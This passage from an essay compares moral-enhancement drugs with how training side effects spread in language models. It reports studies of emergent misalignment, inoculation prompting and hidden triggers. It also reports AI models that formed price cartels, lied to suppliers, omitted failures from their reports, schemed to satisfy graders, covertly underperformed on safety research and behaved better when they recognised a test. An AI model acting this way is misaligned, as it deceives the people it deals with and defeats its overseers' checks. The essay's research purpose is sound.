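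The researchers also found that different datasets do not always produce the same misalignment direction. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In an Olmo model, the similarity was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and risky financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model instead raised the rate to 15.3 per cent.

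This is a serious problem for the idea that all harmful training strengthens the same evil character. Domingues and colleagues also mention work by Wang's team in which training on insecure code tended to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice led to directly harmful recommendations. A model could still have several bad characters that different datasets bring out.

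*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* offers further evidence against a persona by comparing fine-tuning with an instruction to act evil, but the comparison does not clearly separate fine-tuning from playing a character. When four of the original models were instructed to act evil, their evilness had almost no correlation on average with distance from the training data (−0.08), compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. However, the results varied widely between models. In the Olmo model the correlation was −0.66 after the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, while in a Gemma model the instruction produced a correlation of +0.69.

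Similarity and persona may also explain different things. In the formula for a single layer, similar representations make h · h′ large, which helps determine how far a lesson spreads but not whether it makes answers better or worse. If distance depends only on the prompts, secure and insecure answers to the same requests are equally far from a question about marriage, yet only training on the insecure answers makes the model recommend murder. An explanation based on similarity must therefore also include what the examples teach.

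Domingues and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that why narrow training spreads "remains contested", because supporters of each explanation have used different models, data and training methods. The best-supported claim is the more modest one that training often reaches a general change more easily than a narrow one.

### Shared components and shared receptors

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for a language model's counterpart to the receptors that many brain functions share. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on the medical, financial and sports advice from Turner's 2025 study, then searched for the attention heads that contributed most to each copy's misalignment direction. Heads are the separate units of a layer's attention mechanism, and this model has 16 in each layer.

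The researchers chose the five most important heads in each copy from 368 candidates, and three of the five were the same in every copy. They then replaced the output of each copy's five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned replies | After replacing the five chosen heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
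| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Haseeb and Tahir also moved the output of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned copy to another. On average, this restored between 59 and 119 per cent of the heads' original effect on the preference for misaligned replies, so the different harmful datasets had changed the same heads in largely interchangeable ways. But the final tests used only nine questions and a small model, and all three datasets consisted of advice. A copy trained on code might rely on different heads, as the low similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code in the Olmo model suggests.

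Many dispositions can depend on one small part of a model, just as they can depend on one type of receptor in the brain. A more careful choice of training examples does not necessarily change this, and neither does a more selective drug.

The comparison between drugs and training also fails because, unlike a drug, training data has content. Citalopram blocks the serotonin transporter in the same way whatever the doctor hopes to achieve. But in Betley's controls, changing only the answers, or only the user's stated reason for wanting insecure code (such as educational purposes), made a large difference to how far the effects of training spread.

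Training can also separate functions that normally change together. In Soligo and Turner's models, training with the KL penalty changed the medical advice but left other answers largely unchanged. A doctor cannot similarly choose which of a receptor's functions a drug will leave unchanged, although a chemist may be able to design a drug for a different receptor.

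## Side effects of training meant to improve a model

Supporters of moral bioenhancement want to change people for the better, and doctors prescribe citalopram to help their patients. The drugs are therefore more fairly compared with training that developers expected to improve a model than with the experiments on insecure code and bad medical advice, which used answers no developer would want. There is less evidence about training meant to improve a model, because companies usually change many things from one model to the next and seldom explain which change caused an unwanted result.

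### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users noticed that the updated model praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the main one, which had limited sycophancy. The usual tests and a trial with a small share of users gave good results. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update even though some expert testers felt the model's manner was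 slightly off.

The sycophancy was spillover, since nobody intended it, but it arose differently from the harmful advice that followed training on insecure code. The code examples contained no advice about marriage, whereas the thumbs-up ratings probably rewarded agreement directly. OpenAI wanted helpful answers but chose a measure that also favoured flattering ones. A more accurate measure might have prevented this, as one would expect if the reduction thesis is true.

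### Business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, six weeks after Opus 4.7. The new model's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 had been trained partly on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents, such as other AI systems that try to cheat the model. This was sensible, because a model that buys things for a company should not pay fraudsters. But Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8.

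The difference showed in Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. The model finds suppliers by email, bargains with them, stocks the machine and sets prices, and its score is its final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that several earlier Claude models, including Opus 4.7, had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and Andon Labs found none of the other misconduct.

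Opus 4.8 was also a worse trader. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price Opus 4.8 accepted.

Some of the lost profit probably had another cause, because the missing business training can't explain why Opus 4.8 earned almost twice as much when it reasoned less. At the highest effort setting, where a model reasons longest before it acts, Opus 4.8 finished with 73 per cent less money than Opus 4.7. Two settings lower, it finished with only 27 per cent less. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory, so it had to summarise its notes more often and forgot more.

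### Which changes came from the removal?

Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 in several tests unrelated to vending machines. In one, Anthropic gave models a record of coding work that had partly failed and asked them to summarise it. Opus 4.8 omitted important failures 3.7 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview, a more capable Claude model, omitted them 27.6 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.7 did only slightly better. In another test, where the data contained faulty measurements, Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model that never reported a misleading result. Anthropic also announced that Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to fail to mention flaws in its own code.

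Other results were worse, including one on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email, and hopes the model will follow them. The table compares the two models without additional safeguards. The prompt-injection figures are for models that reason before they answer.

| Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Does Anthropic attribute the change to the removal? |
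|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench balance, highest effort | $10,937 | $2,992 | Yes, in part |
| Vending-Bench balance, two settings lower | $7,971 | $5,787 | Yes, in part |
| Wrong answers after a careless reading of code | 25% | 0% | No |
| Successful injections per attempt, coding | 2.3% | 7.0% | No |
| Successful injections per attempt, computer use | 0.5% | 7.1% | No |
| Successful injections per attempt, web browsing | 40.0% | 31.5% | No |
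| Harmful computer tasks refused | 89.3% | 81.7% | No |

Anthropic attributes the model's cleaner conduct in Vending-Bench to the removal, along with the greater vulnerability to scammers and the weaker negotiation that reduced its profits. It doesn't attribute the gains in the other honesty tests or the weaker resistance to prompt injection to the removal. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, a news article, does credit the removal with at least part of the model's greater honesty.

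The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, strongly suspects that the removal also explains the injection results. This is plausible, because scams and prompt injections both exploit a model's trust in what it reads. But Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 mistakes harmless content for an attack less often, so the company may instead have accepted more risk in exchange for fewer false alarms. Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 in the web-browsing test, but testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, which put the older model at a disadvantage.

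Removing the business component could account for most of Opus 4.8's gain in honesty or very little of it. To help find out how much, Anthropic could train two copies of the same model, one with the component and one without, and give both the same tests. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7 is a poor substitute because Opus 4.8 also does better on nearly all tests of ability, so the two must differ in other ways.

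The honesty tests may overstate how honest Opus 4.8 is, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. When asked, Opus 4.8 could distinguish real tasks from artificial copies 79 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for Opus 4.7. Anthropic tried to check for this effect by suppressing the internal signals linked to recognising a test, and the model's behaviour changed only modestly.

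Training also had an unwanted effect on Opus 4.8. In about 0.1 per cent of the training episodes that Anthropic reviewed, the model speculated about how to satisfy its grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic considered this the most worrying trend in the model's training because a model might learn to prioritise appearing to succeed. It found no resulting increase in misconduct.

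In November 2026, OpenAI reported that a model covertly did worse work on safety research. The cause of this change is unknown, so nobody has shown that it is spillover.

### Better conduct or better motives?

Douglas's definition of moral enhancement requires better motives, and Opus 4.8's better behaviour does not show that its motives improved. Andon Labs noticed that when the model decided against something unethical, its reasoning usually mentioned possible penalties rather than ethics. In one run, it rejected a price-fixing scheme as risky and probably against the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had rejected such schemes because it put integrity above short-term gains. A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why it acts. Opus 4.8 also often realised that it was in a simulation, where cheating would hurt nobody.

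The deception soon returned in newer models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, falsely told a supplier that a rival distributor had quoted a lower price. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes while setting a Vending-Bench record, and that it broke 11 truces with other sellers, compared with two for a GPT model.

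Lying to a supplier can be profitable, so a capable model may learn to do it in any game scored only on money. Business training that rewards profit and does not penalise lies teaches some dishonesty directly, much as GPT-4o probably learned to agree from thumbs-up ratings. Even if the training penalises every lie the designers can detect, the model could still become more ready to treat others as opponents in general, including users. Anthropic has not said which of these happened in Opus 4.7.

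A company that removes the training avoids both problems but loses the skill. Similarly, when patients with Parkinson's disease stop taking a dopamine agonist, the gambling tends to fade, but they lose the drug's help with movement. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it said it was working on training that would restore the business skills without the dishonesty. In September 2026, it said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour.

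### Training one value at a time

The business training was one component among many, so its own effects are hard to measure. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training models on one value at a time. They used 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and not moralising at users, and four open models from the Olmo and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion weights.

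The researchers trained each model in two ways. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 written examples of behaviour that fitted the value. They also used direct preference optimisation, which trained it on 4,000 pairs of answers to favour the answer in each pair that fitted the value better. Existing data had enough suitable pairs for only 49 of the values. Each combination of model, value and method produced a separate fine-tuned copy, 460 in all.

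They then tested the copies in 11,188 situations where two values recommend different actions. In one, a gardener with no time for research demands a definite answer about pruning roses before a frost, although the advice available is contradictory. A grading model scored how well each response fitted each value, which gave an average score for every value between 0 and 1. For a rise, the effect (G) is a share of the available room, as in EMERGE. For a fall from a to a′, it is a share of what the model had to lose:

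G = (a′ − a) / a

Training had the intended effect on the target value, averaging between 0.26 and 0.42 depending on the model and method. Liu's team gives more detail for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on pairs of answers.

| | Effect (G) | Change in the score itself |
|---|---|---|
| Trained value, on average | +0.33 | +0.17 |
| Other values, average size in either direction | 0.18 | 0.10 |
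| Largest fall in any value | −0.79 | −0.70 |

The other values therefore shifted by more than half as much as the target did. These averages are close to those of the imaginary Instrument A, which moved its target by 0.3 and everything else by 0.2. A was meant to resemble a drug, but these shifts came from training on thousands of chosen examples of a single good value. In the worst case, training on one value almost eliminated another, a far larger side effect than any of A's.

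Several features of the study make the side effects look larger than they might be in ordinary use. Every test situation forces a choice between two values, so a model can seldom do better on one without doing worse on the other, whereas these values conflict less often in daily conversation. The average change in the other values also ignores direction, so it includes welcome increases. Finally, the study compares the trained model with the model before this training, rather than with a matched control trained on pairs of answers unrelated to any of the values, so some of the shift may come from preference training in general. Chance variation in the test is a less likely explanation, because each value appeared in about 340 situations.

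The side effects were similar from model to model. When Liu's team used the same method on different models, the patterns of side effects had correlations of 0.87 to 0.94. When the method differed, the correlations fell to between 0.58 and 0.69, even for the same model. The two methods used different data, so the same value can have different side effects depending on how developers teach it. The choice of model mattered less, whereas a drug's effects can vary greatly from person to person.

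It is hard to tell from descriptions of admirable values which ones will weaken others when a model is trained on them. The similarity between two values' descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with how much training on one value shifted the other. The correlation rose to 0.45 when the researchers instead measured similarity from the models' internal activity as the models gave answers that supported or opposed each value.

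Liu and colleagues also mention two studies of well-meant training that made models more sycophantic. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that models trained to be warmer and more empathetic made substantially more errors and were more likely to promote conspiracy theories or give bad advice. Arnav Arora and colleagues found that training on various beneficial values made models more validating and more sycophantic. Earp, Douglas and Savulescu had a similar worry about increasing empathy in people, because more empathy does not always lead to better conduct.

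### When good conduct spreads

Good behaviour can also spread beyond the situations a model was trained on. When Li, Phuong and Tan trained GPT-4.1 to admit false answers to factual questions, it also began to admit secret objectives. Liu's team cites a 2026 paper by Akshay Jagadeesh and colleagues, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, in which training on specific positive traits improved behaviour in a variety of tests. Opus 4.8 may be another example. Anthropic trains its models to be honest, and it believes that its tests of honest reporting differ significantly from the training data. If so, the model did well on them because its honesty training carried over to new situations.

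The large falls in Liu's study suggest that training a model on one good value does not always strengthen the others, as it would if they all belonged to one good character. However, the test was built on conflicts between values, so it was bound to produce some falls. When the team sorted 266 values by how an Olmo model represented them, it found four groups, roughly concerned with care for the user, rigour, the welfare of society, and professional and intellectual integrity. This grouping matched the side effects of training better than two earlier classifications based on what the values mean.

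The choice of values also affects how well a model keeps to them under pressure. Liu's team trained 64 copies of a Qwen model on different sets of six values. They then added an answer to the conversation that violated one of those values, as if the model had given it, and had the user ask for more. Copies trained on values that the model represented similarly were more likely to return to good conduct (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions did not significantly predict this. A developer could therefore choose values that reinforce one another, but a set chosen only for this reason might omit a value that users need.

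## Attempts to keep training narrow

Developers cannot always avoid a harmful lesson by choosing better examples, because bad ones get into large datasets by accident and a model may learn to cheat on a test that allows it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train on flawed data without changing a model's behaviour elsewhere. These methods are the most direct test of the relocation thesis, because each tries to make the same training more precise.

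### Adding good examples

The simplest remedy is dilution, or mixing good examples in with the bad ones. Bad examples can make the model slightly more likely to give a harmful reply to an ordinary question, and good examples counteract this. A company that discovers the problem after training can instead train the model further on good examples.

Both methods do very well on the standard test. Dubiński and colleagues mixed Betley's insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the resulting models the usual eight questions. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1 per cent. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, after which it gave misaligned answers about 0.1 per cent of the time.

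The choice of good examples matters too. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found that adding more randomly chosen conversations reduced misalignment but made more of the replies incoherent. To avoid this, they selected answers to which an aligned model assigned a high probability and several deliberately misaligned models assigned a low one. They also removed refusals, which were common among the top-ranked answers and caused some of the incoherence. Adding 5 per cent of these selected examples reduced misalignment by an average of 94 per cent in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights.

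### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting keeps the bad answers but adds an instruction to the training prompts that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour. Developers leave the instruction out after training. Two groups introduced the method in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. One group, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to prevent emergent misalignment.

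Tan's team suggests that the method works because a model learns little from an answer to which it already gives a high probability. Suppose a model gives a bad answer a probability of 5 per cent. The loss is then about 3.0. If the instruction raises the probability to 90 per cent, the loss falls to about 0.1, and training changes the weights much less. The team thinks that the requests for teaching examples in Betley's control experiment worked in a similar way.

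In a simple demonstration, the team trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Inoculation separated two habits that always appeared together in the data, but it also made the model learn the capitals less well.

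The instruction about malice greatly reduced misalignment in models trained on insecure code, cheating at tasks or unpopular artistic tastes, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. An instruction that mentioned hidden errors in the code also worked, but a very similar one that did not mention them failed.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four other kinds of flawed data. In one experiment, they trained a Qwen model only on programs that cheated, passing the one visible test but failing others. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after this training than before. But the method can be sensitive to wording. In an experiment on sycophancy, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as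 if" it was.

### Restricting changes inside the model

Regularisation adds a penalty to the loss to limit how much a model changes. Soligo and Turner trained a model on bad medical advice and kept the effect narrow with a KL penalty on changes to its answers on other subjects. Kaczér's team applied a KL penalty to the training examples themselves. This needs no extra data, but it also discourages the model from learning the intended task.

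The team also tested preventive steering, which adds an "evil" direction to the model's activity during training. Because the added direction already shifts the model's activity that way, training doesn't have to shift the weights as much. The researchers remove the direction after training, so the method resembles inoculation, with a change to the model's activity in place of a written instruction.

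The table gives averages for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model over four datasets: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. The right-hand column shows how well the model learned the harmful task in its training examples, so a remedy without drawbacks would leave that figure unchanged.

| Remedy | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers on the trained subject |
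|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| Random good examples | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| Selected good examples | 1.0% | 36.3% |

Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. Inoculation worked better in a larger Qwen model. A fifth method, which penalised changes in the model's internal activity, had almost no effect on misalignment.

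Some remedies also made harmless tasks harder to learn. Kaczér and colleagues taught the model a form of algebra in which the operators had swapped meanings. Ordinary training raised its score from about zero to between 30 and 38 per cent, but with the KL penalty it stayed at about zero. The penalty did not impair learning when the task was to answer questions in Faroese, so the problem may be limited to tasks that contradict what a model has already learned. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, ordinary training raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66 to 91 per cent. With preventive steering, accuracy stayed at 66 per cent or fell to 38, depending on the strength of the steering. Adding good examples hardly affected learning in any of these tests.

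Concept ablation, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes the directions that represent an unwanted concept from a model's activity during training. Nadaf similarly removed the persona subspace, which prevented misalignment but also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Removing the same directions from the weight updates had no effect, so the method seems to depend on changing what the model can represent during training.

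Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, developed a gentler method. They split the activity of one layer of Llama-3.1-8B into tens of thousands of features and found 20 that could both cause and reverse misalignment. They then penalised training only when it moved one of these features in the harmful direction. For features that become stronger in misaligned models, the loss is:

L = L_task + λ Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

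Here z is the feature's strength during training, z₀ is its strength in the original model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If a feature becomes weaker in misaligned models, z and z₀ swap places.

Blocking these features reduced misalignment by an average of 93 per cent across six topics. Performance on the trained task fell by about 4 per cent, and incoherent replies rose by 2.7 percentage points. The researchers had found the features using bad financial advice, but blocking them also worked for the other topics.

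But when training continued, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu could remove it by restoring the original activity in the blocked layer, which suggests that the misalignment now depended on other features in or before that layer. When they found and blocked some of these features too, misalignment stayed lower. The penalty had moved the cause of the misalignment to other activity in the model, which could not be detected by checking the original 20 features.

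### When prompts resemble the training data

In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues tested for conditional misalignment by formatting the eight questions to resemble the training data. They told the models trained on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations to write each answer inside a Python code template. The questions still concerned subjects such as boredom and marriage, and the team excluded replies that were mostly code.

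| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, with template | GPT-4.1, with template |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Reducing the share of insecure code from 90 to 20 per cent made little difference to GPT-4o's answers in the template, and some misalignment remained even at 5 per cent. On individual questions, adding more insecure code sometimes reduced misalignment, so a developer could not safely use results from one mixture to judge another. An open model, DeepSeek-V3.1, showed the same overall pattern, and did so again when the team replaced the insecure code with bad security advice and added a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

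A topic can also trigger misaligned answers. In another experiment, the team trained models on 6,000 recipes, in which the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. When 20 per cent of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3 per cent of the time to one who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. It also did as well as the original model on a standard test of truthfulness. GPT-4.1, by contrast, gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10 per cent of the recipes were poisonous.

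Training on good examples afterwards left much less misalignment. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers in the Python template only 0.41 per cent of the time, though the original model never did. More misalignment remained in a study of more realistic training. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat at tasks. The misalignment disappeared in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the models acted as agents.

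The team also returned to Betley's control experiment, in which users asked for insecure code to use in teaching. GPT-4.1 models trained on these examples gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o. In GPT-4.1, the user's stated purpose therefore limited the spread of misalignment but did not fully prevent it.

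### Triggers that are hard to guess

After inoculation, the most obvious trigger for misalignment is the inoculation instruction itself. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on five harmful datasets, using the instruction about malice. The resulting models gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time without the instruction and 48.1 per cent of the time with it. Other triggers were harder to foresee. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring back misalignment in models trained on insecure code. Dubiński's team got the same effect in GPT-4.1 by telling it to be a direct, honest assistant. That instruction had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

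One dataset included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The questions for these answers all asked for the same unusual format, and the rest of the dataset was ordinary. Models trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31 per cent of the time when asked for their names in that format. The team then inoculated ten copies by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Inoculation failed in one copy, but most of the others claimed to be Hitler nearly every time with the instruction and almost never without it.

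The copies also adopted the persona at substantial rates when told "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", though the rates varied greatly from copy to copy. A second inoculation instruction, about well-known people of the 20th century, left much narrower triggers, mainly close paraphrases of the instruction. Inoculation can therefore leave a trigger that is easy or very hard to describe, depending on the instruction.

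Kwon's team found a partial explanation. They compared a model's internal activity before it answered a prompt with its average activity on the inoculated training examples. The more similar the two were, the more strongly the prompt tended to bring back misalignment, with a correlation of 0.89 in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Similarity in wording between the prompt and the inoculation instruction had a correlation of 0.67. In a model twice the size, the figures were 0.77 and 0.51. Developers could use internal similarity to decide which prompts to test first, but they would still have to think of the prompts.

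Harmless prompts do not always trigger misalignment. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated one of Dubiński's experiments with Qwen3-32B and found only 3 misaligned answers among 721 with a harmless prompt similar to the inoculation instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied inoculation earlier in training, using an invented word, and found more sensitivity to prompts. Every related prompt increased misalignment, and prompts that negated the instruction often did too.

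### What reduced the remainder

Training on a model's own outputs can reduce conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, paired with an inoculation instruction that asked for wrong answers. One set of answers came from the model they were training and another from a different model. They then measured misalignment with the instruction present.

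| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

GPT-4.1 had a shorter instruction than the other two models, so the three models' results are not strictly comparable. GPT-4.1 did even better when the data was insecure code or bad security advice for teaching. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers then removed almost all of the conditional misalignment.

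The likely reason is that a model's own answers are already probable under the instruction, so it has less to learn from them. To test this, the team ranked answers from five models by how probable each was for the model being trained. DeepSeek's misalignment rate was 0.2 per cent after training on the most probable answers and 8.7 per cent after training on the fourth most probable. Qwen3-32B's rates were 2.7 and 15.8 per cent, so it can also benefit from inoculation if the answers are probable enough. Without inoculation, training a model on its own answers does not protect it from misalignment. GPT-4.1 became more misaligned when trained on its own bad security advice than on another model's.

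Including written reasoning in the training examples also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek. The reasoning might give a wrong answer an innocent explanation, such as that the user wants one as part of a game. After training with this reasoning, the misalignment rate was 3.1 per cent with the instruction present, compared with 6.3 per cent when the team removed the reasoning from the same answers. Reasoning did not help in Qwen3-32B, where the rate was 17 per cent.

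These results may explain why inoculation seems to work better in commercial training, where reinforcement learning uses a model's own outputs, often with reasoning. MacDiarmid's team reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in that setting, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. But the team's tests did not include the inoculation instruction, so they may have missed some conditional misalignment.

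Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They collected an inoculated model's answers without the instruction, then trained the model to give the same answers when the instruction was present. In three models, misalignment fell to nearly zero with the instruction, and it also fell with paraphrases and indirect cues. Each test used only 40 answers, so a model that misbehaved 3 per cent of the time would have had about a 30 per cent chance of giving no bad answers. The method also requires developers to know a trigger. They know one after inoculation because they wrote the instruction, but they may not know about a few poisoned recipes in a large dataset.

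### Less misalignment, or better hidden?

The remedies can reduce misalignment and still make it harder to find, as a rough calculation shows. Dubiński's team reports that GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions 20 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent of the time when prompts evoked coding. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the training data, the rates were at most 0.4 and 22.3 per cent. If 5 per cent of users' questions resembled the training data, dilution would reduce the overall rate from about 22 to 1.5 per cent. But the share of misaligned answers that occur in coding contexts would rise from about 15 to 75 per cent, so a tester who asked only ordinary questions would miss most of the problem.

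The rates come from different experiments and the 5 per cent is invented, but dilution is clearly an improvement for most users. The improvement is much smaller for a company whose customers are all programmers, and a clean result on the standard test would be misleading there.

In this example, dilution did not really move the misalignment. The untreated model was already most misaligned in coding contexts, and dilution reduced misalignment much more in other contexts. The Hitler experiment is a better example of relocation. When given the instruction about unexpected characters, models never claimed to be Hitler without inoculation but nearly always did with it. Inoculation does not always have this effect, since inoculated DeepSeek models were less misaligned than untreated ones even with the inoculation instruction present.

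Dubiński's team did not test KL penalties or preventive steering, so these methods might still leave conditional misalignment. The team also notes that Kaczér's selected examples are a form of dilution, so they could hide misalignment in the same way. Most of these studies measure misalignment with variants of the same eight questions, and Domingues and colleagues found that these can miss changes in deception.

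### Do drugs have hidden triggers?

Some drug effects also depend on the situation. Citalopram and propranolol changed judgements only in personal dilemmas, so a trial that used only impersonal ones would have found no effect. In Declerck's study, oxytocin seemed to make low-trusting men more trusting only when they had no contact with their partners.

Like conditional misalignment, these effects show up in some tests and not in others. But they did not arise from an attempt to make a drug more precise. Conditional misalignment also appears in situations that resemble the training examples, and a drug has no training examples. The compulsions caused by dopamine agonists are a closer parallel, but they may have replaced a different side effect, whereas conditional misalignment is the original side effect appearing in fewer situations.

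Drugs might still have effects that appear only in particular social settings, such as arguments at home or dealings with a rival at work. A few laboratory tasks could hardly detect such effects.

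## Forecasting side effects before the intervention

Side effects do less harm when people know about them in advance. A doctor who knows that a dopamine agonist can cause gambling can warn the patient's family, and a developer who expects a dataset to make a model dishonest can leave it out of training. Warnings about drugs come mostly from experience with patients. Researchers have begun to forecast the side effects of training language models and to check how often the forecasts are right.

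### What drug testing catches

Before anyone takes a new drug, chemists measure its receptor profile, which is how strongly it binds to many proteins. Researchers can use the profile to predict harm from proteins they already understand. For example, they now know that activating 5-HT2B receptors can damage heart valves, so they can check a new Parkinson's drug for this action. Behaviour is harder to predict this way. Pramipexole binds preferentially to D3 receptors, but to forecast compulsive gambling from that, researchers would have needed to know how these receptors affect the pursuit of rewards. They still disagree about whether D3 receptors cause the gambling.

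Clinical trials catch common effects that researchers ask about or patients report. A trial that gives a drug to 151 patients, as TEMPO-2 did, has a 78 per cent chance of including at least one case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in a hundred, but only a 14 per cent chance if it occurs in one in a thousand. For moral effects, the choice of questions matters more than the number of patients. Researchers testing a blood-pressure drug measure blood pressure and record complaints such as dizziness, but they don't ask patients about moral dilemmas such as the trolley problem.

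After approval, regulators collect reports of suspected side effects, which are useful for detecting rare and striking changes, such as a careful man suddenly gambling away his savings. But someone has to notice the change and suspect the drug, and the moral effects in laboratory studies are too small for that. In the experiment with electric shocks, citalopram increased aversion to harming a stranger by a d of about 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person on citalopram would be more averse than a randomly chosen person on placebo 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the drug did nothing. Propranolol's effect on racial bias was average differences of less than a tenth of a second in how fast people pressed a key.

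### Hindsight and the moral effects of drugs

Levy and colleagues consider the moral effects of some drugs unsurprising. For example, drugs for attention disorders improve impulse control, so they can make people less likely to harm others. They think the moral effects of propranolol, SSRIs and drugs that affect oxytocin were much harder to foresee. If further research confirms that propranolol reduces racial bias, they write, it will be a clear example of a widely used drug with "utterly unexpected" effects on behaviour.

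This division partly reflects hindsight. Their unsurprising drugs include pramipexole, but Kelley and colleagues describe the first reports of compulsive behaviour on dopamine agonists as unanticipated. Propranolol's effect on implicit bias, meanwhile, did not completely surprise the people who tested it. Levy's team explains that fear-like reactions in the amygdala seem to contribute to implicit bias and that propranolol reduces the amygdala's response to emotional pictures, so one might expect the drug to reduce bias. But researchers tested this idea only after the drug had been widely used for decades.

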